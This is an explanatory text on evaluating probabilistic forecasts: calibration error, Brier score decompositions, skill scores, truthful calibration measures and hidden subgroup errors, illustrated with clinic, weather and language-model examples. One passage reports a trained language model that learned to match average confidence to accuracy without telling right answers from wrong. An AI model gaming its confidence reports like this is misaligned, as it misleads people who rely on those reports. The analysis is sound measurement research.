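| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement has a much lower ECE than every serious method. Its ECE of 0.18 is the difference, in percentage points, between the network's accuracy on the 10,000 images and on the 40,000. It also scored 0.18 on two other calibration measures, one of them a smoothed version of ECE.

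Accuracy and ECE together cannot reveal mean replacement. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, and mean replacement does not change that. ECE depends only on whether confidence matches accuracy, and a constant confidence equal to the accuracy does. But mean replacement removes the information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Someone who wanted a person to check the 4,000 least certain images could pick them out using the original network's confidences, but not after mean replacement, because every image then has the same confidence.

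Log loss and the Brier score both got worse, so either one would have exposed the problem. But log loss rose as much as it did partly because the leftover probability was spread evenly over the other 999 classes. With a confidence of about 85%, each of those classes gets a probability of about 0.00015. The log loss for an image is then 0.16 if the answer is right and about 8.8 if it is wrong, so the wrong answers account for about 1.31 of the total of 1.45. If the leftover probability had followed the network's own ranking of the other classes, log loss would probably have risen less. The Brier score, which rose by about a fifth, exaggerates the damage less.

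This trick can matter even when nobody uses it deliberately. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and variants of ECE. They want new work to report a proper scoring rule as well, but they don't dispute the earlier papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

### Measures that a forecaster can improve by lying

Forecasters who know the true probabilities can sometimes get a lower calibration error by stating different ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot do much better by stating anything else. Of the existing measures it examined, only proper scoring rules were truthful. But these are not really measures of calibration. The Brier score, for example, is 0.25 even for a forecaster who correctly says 50% before every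 toss of a fair coin.

Their main example uses blocks of three days. On the first day of each block, a fair coin toss determines whether it rains. The second day is always dry and the third is always wet, so an honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 blocks, the number of rainy first days typically differs from 500 by about 13, so the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.004.

A dishonest forecaster can get the ECE to zero. They forecast 50% on the first day of each three-day block. If it rains that day, they say 50% again on the second day, knowing it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% on the third day, knowing it will rain. Each block then has one wet and one dry day with a forecast of 50%, so the record is perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster has hidden what they knew about one day in three, and their Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

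To make this harder, Haghtalab and colleagues also proposed a measure that averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the days. A forecaster who shifts today's forecast to cancel yesterday's error gains little, because many of the subsets include only one of the two days. Under this measure, the expected error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

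If the forecaster must state all forecasts before seeing any outcomes, and the cases are independent, a measure can be perfectly truthful. Hartline and colleagues found the first one. It works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the cases into those with forecasts below it and those with forecasts above it.
2. In each group, add up forecast minus outcome and square the sum.
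3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

For an honest forecaster, the expected square in each group is the variance of the number of events in that group. Variances of independent events add, so the total is the same wherever the threshold falls. Putting more cases into one group therefore no longer reduces the chance error.

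For any calibrated forecaster with randomly drawn cases, the expected value of this measure equals the Brier score divided by the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, the better-informed forecaster, who uses ten values, now has the lower expected value, about 0.00017, compared with 0.00025 for the one who always says 0.5. The measure removes the incentive to lie, but it does not reliably identify the better-informed forecaster from a single record, because the constant forecaster's value can easily be several times higher or lower than 0.00025.

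Lu and colleagues extended the approach to forecasts with many classes. They tested versions of one image classifier trained on different amounts of data. When they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the usual ECE but stayed the same under their truthful measures.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that perfect truthfulness is impossible if the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather on each of the first 100 days, and rain is certain on the next 100. By an unlikely chance, the first 100 days are all dry. An honest forecaster will have said 50% on those days and will say 100% on the rest, so the record will show no rain on any day with a 50% forecast and look badly miscalibrated. If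 the forecaster instead keeps saying 50%, the record will show rain on exactly half of the days with that forecast. Any measure that can tell calibrated records from miscalibrated ones will favour this dishonest record, at least if it ignores the order of the days. The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order.

The event has a probability of 1 in 2^100, so the expected gain from lying is tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure for which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially as the record gets longer, so the impossibility result hardly matters in practice. To build the measure, they start from the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

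### Constant confidence in language models

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model can appear well calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence for every question. They therefore report the Brier score and AUROC along with ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC with ECE for the same reason. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) also includes the Brier score, and replaces binned ECE with a smoothed version that has no settings to choose.

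The problem is worst for models that are usually right. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and assigns 97% confidence to every answer, its ECE is only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness but keeps ECE because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it.

Training can also unintentionally produce something close to mean replacement. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the squared error of its confidence. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly learned to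 shift between a few frequently used values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

This happened even though the penalty was the Brier score, which is proper. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence values it tries, and it rarely tried low ones. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Teaching the model to use the whole range of confidence values before this training improved both its calibration and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

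Even when no forecast is constant, confidence measures with nearly equal ECEs can differ greatly in resolution, which is how much the observed frequencies vary across forecasts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models state, the agreement among their repeated answers, and a signal from their internal states. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to distinguish statistically, but agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is imperfect because these figures come from partly different sets of questions.

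Adding a Brier score for confidence is not enough either, because a model can do well on it by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Chidambaram and Ge show that a classifier that is always wrong can have a confidence Brier score close to zero if there are many classes and its confidence is low enough. Finlay and colleagues guard against this in training by also rewarding correct answers.

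## Comparing a forecaster with the constant forecast

The Brier score can detect a constant forecast that the calibration error misses, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the constant forecast would have scored on the same cases. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day scores 0.21. Where it rains on 5% of days, someone who says 5% every day scores 0.0475. A score of 0.10 would therefore be good in the first town but poor in the second.

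### Murphy's decomposition

Take all the cases at one score level. Their forecast is v, and the event happens in a share f of them. Those cases have a squared error of (1 − v)², and the rest have v². The average squared error at this level is

f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = (v − f)² + f(1 − f).

Now average over all levels, weighting each by its number of cases. The average of f is the base rate b, and the average of f² is b² plus the variance of f. The average of f(1 − f) is therefore b(1 − b) minus the variance of f, which gives

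Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average of (v − f)², the squared gap between forecast and observed frequency. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The name is confusing, because a high value is bad.
- Resolution is the average of (f − b)², or how far the observed frequencies at the different score levels spread around the base rate. A high value is good.
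- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends on the events and not on the forecaster.

Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973, and Hebling Vieira (2026) derives it in a few lines in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*. Other strictly proper scoring rules decompose in the same way. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) proved this for yes-or-no events in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the result to events with more than two outcomes.

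The constant forecast has only one score level, where f equals b, so its reliability and resolution are both zero and its Brier score equals the uncertainty. Mean replacement removes all resolution because it gave every image the same confidence. A forecaster has a lower Brier score than the constant forecast exactly when its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

In the clinic, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The age-only forecaster gives 80% of the patients a forecast 10 points below the base rate and 20% of them a forecast 40 points above it. Its resolution is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04.

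| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Age only | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Marker only | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1575 | 0.25 |
| True risk | 0 | 0.0765 | 0.1335 | 0.36 |

The last column is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the constant forecast's. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy divided by the total possible gain. The constant forecast has a skill of 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always right has a skill of 1, and anyone who does worse than the constant forecast has a negative skill.

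Even the forecaster who knows the true risk reaches a skill score of only 0.36, because age and the marker do not determine who goes to hospital. A low skill score can therefore mean either that the forecaster is poor or that the event is hard to predict from the recorded features. The other three forecasters score lower because patients with the same forecast have different true risks (the grouping loss).

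A forecaster can also have a positive skill score and still make large errors for some patients. One calibrated forecaster from the clinic gave 22% to a cell that included the older patients with the marker, whose true risk is 95%, and 48% to patients with a much lower risk. Its resolution is 0.014, so its skill is 0.07.

The computer model that the clinic tried had a calibration error of 5 percentage points. If we treat every patient in a bin as having the bin's average forecast, the model's reliability is 0.004 and its resolution is 0.049, which gives a Brier score of 0.165. It therefore scores better than both the constant and the age-only forecaster, although both are perfectly calibrated. The model's calibration errors add little to its Brier score because errors of a few points are small once squared.

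### Poor calibration and poor resolution in practice

Miscalibration is often easier to fix than low resolution. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017 in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2023). Flares of the chosen strength occurred on 30.3% of the days, so the constant forecast scored 0.211. A Korean forecast called ASSA scored 0.184, and an Irish one called MCSTAT scored 0.193. But ASSA had a reliability of 0.007 and a resolution of only 0.035, while MCSTAT had a reliability of 0.034 and a resolution of 0.052. With perfect recalibration, ASSA would have scored about 0.18 and MCSTAT about 0.16. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration uses the same days as the test.

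The same paper contains an example of forecasts that look better calibrated as they become less useful. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for the probability that the US economy will shrink in a coming quarter. Over 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, the constant scored 0.177, and the economists' average forecast did as follows:

| Quarters ahead | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
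|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.104 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.177 |

Someone who looked only at calibration would choose the forecasts made four quarters ahead, which were no better than the constant.

### Resolution and ranking

A common alternative to resolution is AUC (or AUROC), which measures how well forecasts rank pairs of cases. The clinic's four forecasters have AUCs of 0.50, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.82, which put them in the same order as their resolutions.

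Resolution and AUC can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose a forecaster can identify only the older patients with the marker. It forecasts 95% for them and 22.8% for everyone else, and these forecasts are calibrated. Its resolution is 0.047, higher than the age-only forecaster's 0.04, but its AUC is only 0.65, compared with 0.69. AUC counts the pairs in the right order and ignores how far apart the forecasts are. This forecaster leaves most pairs tied, but it is nearly certain about 100 patients, which improves its Brier score.

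AUC also does not measure calibration. If the forecaster who knows the true risk halved every forecast, the AUC would still be 0.82, but the Brier score would rise from 0.1335 to 0.175. Resolution would not change either, because the same patients would be grouped together at each forecast level. Unlike AUC, resolution does not depend on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who gave 70% to the younger patients and 20% to the older ones would have an AUC of 0.31, but a resolution of 0.04, the same as if the two forecasts were swapped. Of the terms in the Brier score, only reliability would be worse.

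The statistician David Hand's more fundamental objection is that comparing two forecasters by AUC means judging them by different standards. One can write AUC as an average loss over many possible trade-offs between false alarms and missed events, but the weight of each trade-off depends on the forecaster's own scores. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) extends this objection beyond yes-or-no events.

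### What the forecasts are worth for a decision

Suppose that treating a patient incurs a loss of 0.4, a hospital stay incurs a loss of 1, and treatment always prevents the stay. If a calibrated forecast is p, the expected loss without treatment is p, so the clinic should treat whenever p is above 0.4.

With the constant forecast of 30%, the clinic treats nobody and loses 300. With the age-only forecasts, it treats the 200 older patients for 80, and 160 younger ones go to hospital, for a total loss of 240. With the marker-only forecasts, it treats 300 patients for 120, and 105 patients go to hospital, for a total of 225. With the true risks, it treats 400 patients for 160, and 60 of the others go to hospital, for a total of 220.

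For this decision, the marker alone is almost as good as the true risk. A clinic using the marker makes the wrong choice only for the 100 older patients without it. Their true risk of 45% is so close to the threshold that treating them saves just 5 in total.

Other treatment costs give a different picture:

| Treatment cost | Constant | Age only | Marker only | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
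| 0.4 | 300 | 240 | 225 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 280 | 285 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 285 |

If treatment costs 0.1, no forecaster improves on treating everyone. At a cost of 0.6, the age-only forecaster is better than the marker-only one, despite its lower resolution and AUC, because it leads to fewer unnecessary treatments. The best policy without a forecaster also changes with the cost, from treating everyone at 0.1 to treating nobody at 0.4. Briggs and Ruppert's *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* measures skill against a naive policy that depends on both the base rate and the user's losses.

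The Brier score summarises all these decisions. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that it equals the area under a curve of the loss at every threshold. For the clinic, it is the loss per patient in excess of the loss under perfect foresight, averaged over all treatment costs from 0 to 1 and then doubled. A better Brier score therefore means a lower average loss over these costs, but not necessarily a lower loss at the clinic's own cost.

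### When one forecaster is at least as good for everyone

DeGroot and Fienberg asked when every user should prefer one calibrated forecaster to another. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could turn them into calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's, using random choices if necessary. For example, the true risks are more refined than the age-only forecasts. Someone who sees only the true risks can produce the age-only forecasts by relabeling 10% and 50% as 20%, and 45% and 95% as 70%.

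Anyone with the marker-only forecasts can turn them into the equivalent of the odd forecaster's 22% and 48% by randomly swapping patients between the two groups. If they swap 100 of the 700 patients with a forecast of 15% for 100 of the 300 with a forecast of 65%, choosing both sets at random, the lower group has an expected 155 hospital stays among 700 patients (about 22%) and the higher group has 145 among 300 (about 48%). Someone with the marker-only forecasts therefore cannot be worse off than someone with the odd forecaster's.

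For a calibrated forecaster and a treatment cost c, the expected loss per patient is the average of the smaller of c and the forecast. A is at least as refined as B if and only if, for every c, this average is no higher for A than for B. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, A is then also at least as good as B under every proper scoring rule and for decisions with more than two options.

Every calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as the constant forecast, and none is more refined than one who always correctly says 0% or 100%. Many pairs between these extremes can't be ranked by refinement. The marker-only forecaster is better at a treatment cost of 0.4 and the age-only one at 0.6, so neither is more refined. Delong and Wüthrich say that one calibrated forecaster very rarely dominates another in practice. To compare two forecasters, one usually has to choose a scoring rule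 or a particular decision.

A less refined forecaster can still add information. The odd forecaster is inferior to the marker-only one, but someone who has both forecasts can work out which of the four groups a patient belongs to, and hence the true risk. DeGroot and Fienberg show that finding out whether the second forecaster adds anything requires a joint record of both sets of forecasts. Averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, averaging the constant forecast with a perfect one gives 65% before every wet day and 15% before every dry day.

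### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommended in 2007 that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. For yes-or-no events, forecasts are sharp if they are close to 0% or 100%. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) proves a weak version of a conjecture behind this rule. It quotes Gneiting and colleagues' definition of sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so one can compute sharpness before any outcomes are known.

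Sharpness alone does not show skill, since anyone can forecast 0% or 100% every time. But a calibrated forecaster's forecasts equal the observed frequencies, so the variance of the forecasts is the resolution. The constant forecast has zero variance, which makes it the least sharp. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the sharper of two calibrated forecasters scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule, provided that "sharper" means more spread out in the same strict sense as refinement.

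A forecaster who isn't calibrated can improve by becoming less sharp. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. One group practised with cautious probabilities from an image classifier. That group then gave fewer extreme forecasts, and its reliability improved from about 0.06 to 0.04. Its resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the other groups.

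The rule can mislead people who require a forecaster to pass a calibration test before they consider anything else. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared three models that forecast the 1% quantile of daily returns on a US stock index future from 2008 to 2021. Returns should fall below this value on 1% of days. The simplest model used the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days, so its forecasts changed slowly. It was the only one to pass the calibration test, but it had the worst score, 5.11 compared with 4.02 and 4.09 for the other two. The best constant would have scored 5.58. Banking rules rely heavily on calibration tests, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that this reliance may lead regulators to accept the worst model and reject the best.

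### Language models compared with the base rate

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six language models for the probability of 3,000 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The models saw only the question, without web search, news or market prices. Half of the questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025, and the models did as follows on those:

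| Model | Brier score | Constant | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

Li and colleagues also decomposed the Brier score of the Opus forecasts into a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The main weakness was that the forecasts did not separate likely events from unlikely ones well.

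Three of the four Claude models had training data from after June 2025, so they could have seen some of the answers. Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 later questions, about 480 of which resolved before its training data ended in January 2026. The later training data does not seem to have helped much, since Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025, scored slightly better.

Li and colleagues conclude that leading models barely beat the base rate, but their experiment supports this only for the models they tested, and only when those models cannot look anything up. Stronger models have come out since. Many questions about current events are hard for anyone who hasn't read the news for months, and Li and colleagues expect internet access to change the results. They cite a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues that searched for information and came close to the calibration of human crowds on forecasting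 websites.

A language model can also forecast whether its own answer is right. The three confidence signals in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, had nearly equal calibration errors, but on partly different questions. They came from small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions. A simple classifier read the internal states, and the agreement was among ten sampled answers. The comparison is fairer on the 842 questions for which all three signals existed:

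| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal state | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 28% would score 0.202. Stated confidence has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but a skill of only 0.15, while agreement has twice the resolution and a skill of 0.28. Choosing by ECE would therefore select the worst of the three signals. However, agreement takes about ten times as much computation, and all five models belong to one family.

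### Which constant is the fair comparison

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond stating how often an event, such as a temperature above some threshold, happens on each island. If the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, a forecaster who always gives those probabilities has a Brier score of 0.134. A constant forecast of 50%, the base rate over both islands together, scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.46. Measured against each island's own base rate, the forecaster has a skill of zero.

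The difference can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US precipitation forecasts with a measure for yes-or-no predictions that gives 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often heavy precipitation occurs, scored each group and averaged the results.

The clinic's age groups are like the islands. If every doctor already knows the base rate for each age group, the right baseline is the age-only forecaster's Brier score of 0.17. Against that baseline, the age-only forecaster has no skill, the marker-only forecaster's skill falls from 0.25 to 0.07, and the skill of the forecaster who knows the true risk falls from 0.36 to 0.21. But if nobody knew that older patients go to hospital more often, the age-only forecasts would be informative. A sensible baseline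 is therefore the best forecast the user could make without the forecaster.

This matters for both of the language model experiments. Li and colleagues used one constant for nine topics, from weather to politics. If the share of questions that end in "yes" differs between topics, a forecaster using only each topic's share could beat that constant. The 842 questions about the models' own answers came from ten combinations of model and question set, some much easier than others, and the experimenters had adjusted each signal separately for each combination. Before the adjustment, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the signal from internal states (0.09). Afterwards the correlation was 0.83, mostly because both signals now reflected how hard each combination was. Some of the resolution in the table probably also comes from these differences in difficulty.

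Even with a separate constant for each group, the overall skill depends on how the groups are combined. Suppose a forecaster has a skill of 0.5 in a place where it rains half the time and no skill in an equally large desert where it rains on 2% of days. Averaging the two skills gives 0.25, but computing the skill from the averaged Brier scores gives 0.46, because almost all the uncertainty is in the rainy place. Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the skills, or changing the event to one that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that the baseline forecasts get a skill of zero.

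The constant is usually the base rate of the test outcomes, which no forecaster could have known beforehand. This makes little difference in a large group whose base rate is stable. In a group of ten patients with a true base rate of 30%, however, the constant fitted to their outcomes scores 0.189 on average instead of 0.21, which makes real forecasters look worse by comparison. If the base rate changes, the constant has an advantage in large groups too. A forecaster who used last year's base rate of 20% would score 0.22 in a year when the rate is 30%, while the constant fitted to that year's outcomes would score 0.21.

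### How many cases the comparison needs

Two forecasters should be tested on the same cases, so that their squared errors can be subtracted case by case. In the clinic, the age-only forecaster's mean squared error is 0.04 lower than the constant forecast's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.19 across patients. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.19 divided by the square root of the number of patients, so the advantage equals two standard errors after about 90 patients. The marker-only forecaster's mean squared error is 0.0125 lower than the age-only forecaster's, and that difference has a standard deviation of 0.27. This smaller advantage would equal two standard errors only after about 1,800 patients, which is more than the clinic has.

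Comparing case by case helps because some cases are hard for both forecasters. In Li and colleagues' results, the 95% intervals for Opus 4.1 (0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 (0.181 to 0.203) overlap. But the average difference on the questions both models answered was 0.009, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017, so Opus 4.6 was probably slightly worse.

Measured resolution is easier to misread than the Brier score because chance inflates it. If someone sorts 100 of the clinic's patients into ten equal groups at random, the observed frequencies will still differ between groups, and the measured resolution will average about 0.019, nearly half of the age-only forecaster's true resolution. Chance inflates the reliability term by a similar amount, so the two effects largely cancel in the Brier score.

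Testing the parts of a score separately can nevertheless reveal differences that are hard to detect in the total. Dimitriadis and Puke compared US inflation forecasts by professionals and by consumers. The professionals scored better, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

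All these calculations are too optimistic if the cases are not independent. Hamill and Juras point out that forecast errors at neighbouring locations are correlated. If a storm misses a whole region, a forecaster who predicted rain in 100 towns there has made closer to one mistake than 100. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty for a daily record by resampling blocks of consecutive days, so that days with related errors stay together.

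## How calibration on average hides errors in subgroups

The clinic's marker-only forecaster is calibrated, with forecasts of 15% for patients without the marker and 65% for patients with it. But among older patients, 45% of those given a 15% forecast go to hospital, as do 95% of those given a 65% forecast.

Calibration allows this because the observed frequency at a score level is an average. If the level contains several subgroups, then

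f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where f is the observed frequency at the level, f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies in the subgroups, and w₁ and w₂ are the subgroups' shares of the cases there. Calibration requires f to equal the forecast v, but puts no condition on f₁ or f₂ alone. Since the shares add up to 1, the requirement is the same as

w₁(f₁ − v) + w₂(f₂ − v) + … = 0.

If a forecast is calibrated on average across two subgroups but is too low for one, it must be too high for the other, and the smaller subgroup has the larger error.

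### Errors by age in the clinic

Splitting each of the marker-only forecaster's two score levels by age gives:

| Forecast | Age | Patients | Went to hospital | Observed share | Forecast is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Younger | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.15 | Older | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.30 too low |
| 0.65 | Younger | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 too high |
| 0.65 | Older | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.30 too low |

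At each forecast level, the predicted number of hospital stays is 30 too high for younger patients and 30 too low for older ones. Older patients make up one in seven of those with a 15% forecast, so their error per patient is six times as large as the younger patients'. At 65%, they make up one in three, and their error per patient is twice as large.

The constant forecast of 30% is worse for both age groups. It is 40 points too low for older patients, 70% of whom go to hospital, and 10 points too high for younger patients, 20% of whom do. These errors also cancel, because the forecast predicts 80 too few hospital patients in the older group and 80 too many in the younger group.

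Calibration would allow even larger errors. Of the 700 patients with a forecast of 15%, 105 go to hospital, and those 105 could have included all 100 older patients. In general, if a subgroup's share of the cases with forecast v is no larger than v and no larger than 1 − v, its frequency can be anything from 0% to 100%. At a forecast of 65%, that applies to any subgroup with up to 35% of the cases. Forecasts near 0% or 100% restrict the subgroup's frequency more. If a forecast of 1% is calibrated, a subgroup with a tenth of the cases at that level can have a frequency of at most 10%, which is still ten times the forecast.

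High accuracy doesn't rule out such errors either. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible but gives every case the wrong probability. The marker-only forecaster is another example. If the clinic predicted a hospital stay whenever the forecast was above 50%, it would be right about 790 of the 1,000 patients. Someone who knew the true risks could not do better, yet the marker-only forecast differs from the true risk for every patient.

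### Cancellation and dilution

An overall calibration check can miss errors in a subgroup for two reasons. Opposite errors in different subgroups can offset each other (cancellation), or the subgroup can be so small that its errors barely change the total (dilution).

The marker-only forecaster's calibration error (ECE) is 0.30 among older patients and 0.075 among younger ones, but zero overall because the errors in the two groups cancel. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers are exactly those to questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake.

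If 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare kidney disease and a forecaster's predictions are 30 percentage points too low for them, this adds at most 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 to the overall ECE. It adds less if forecasts for other patients at the same score levels are too high. Chance alone would give the clinic's computer model a measured ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 patients, so nobody would notice an extra 0.006. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar case and say they would not trust such a forecaster with decisions about the patients in the small group.

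With a long enough record, we would be able to tell that the overall error is 0.006 and not zero, but we can detect errors that cancel completely only by looking at the subgroups separately. Recalibration can turn dilution into cancellation. If the kidney patients make up 2% of every score level and all other forecasts are right, raising every forecast by 0.006 brings the overall ECE to zero. The forecasts are then still 29.4 percentage points too low for the kidney patients, and 0.6 points too high for everyone else.

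Dividing the overall ECE by a subgroup's share gives an upper bound on the subgroup's error if, at each score level, all subgroups' errors go in the same direction. Each subgroup's share times its error is then part of the total. For example, an overall ECE of 0.006 and a share of 2% would mean an error of at most 0.30 in the subgroup. If errors in different subgroups cancel, the bound no longer holds. For the marker-only forecaster, dividing the overall ECE by the older patients' share gives 0/0.2 = 0, but their actual error is 0.30.

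When errors can't be negative, dividing the average error by a group's share of the population always gives an upper limit on the group's average error. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) discusses prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an outcome, such as the severity of a disease, a stated percentage of the time. If 95% of the intervals contain the outcome, 5% miss, and a hit for one patient doesn't cancel a miss for another. A group with 20% of the patients can have a miss rate of at most 5% / 20% = 25%. But in a group with less than 5% of the patients, every interval could miss.

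A better overall score does not guarantee smaller errors in subgroups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated a numerical outcome for people in groups labelled by gender and ethnicity. They compared a linear model with a random forest, which is more flexible and averages many decision trees. The forest often had lower squared error overall but larger average errors within the groups. A linear model fitted by least squares has errors that average zero in each group with its own indicator among the features, at least on the fitting data. When Ye and Li left out the group indicators, the linear model's errors within the groups grew.

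The clinic's forecasters behave the same way. The marker-only forecaster has a better Brier score than the age-only one, but its forecasts for older patients average 40%, while 70% of those patients go to hospital. The age-only forecaster is right on average in both age groups, but its forecasts for patients with the marker average 37%, while 65% of those patients go to hospital.

### Grouping loss

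The errors in the clinic cancel because some are positive and others are negative. Squared errors can't cancel, so the hidden errors still contribute to the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the forecasts.

Take the cases at one score level, with forecast v, observed frequency f and true risks r that vary from case to case. Their expected Brier score is the average of (v − r)² plus the average of r(1 − r), the part due to chance. Now write v − r as (v − f) + (f − r) and square it. The true risks at the level average f, so the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

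average of (v − r)² = (v − f)² + average of (r − f)².

The first term on the right is the reliability term from Murphy's decomposition. The second is the variance of true risk among cases with the same forecast, and its average over all score levels is the grouping loss. In total,

Brier score = reliability + grouping loss + irreducible loss,

where the irreducible loss is the average of r(1 − r) over all cases. For a calibrated forecaster, reliability is zero, so its Brier score exceeds the best attainable score by exactly the grouping loss.

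This decomposition comes from *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015). Earlier decompositions usually had only two terms, calibration loss and refinement loss, and refinement loss combined errors that a better forecaster could avoid with errors that no forecaster could. Kull and Flach separated these two kinds of error. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux later found a way to estimate grouping loss from data.

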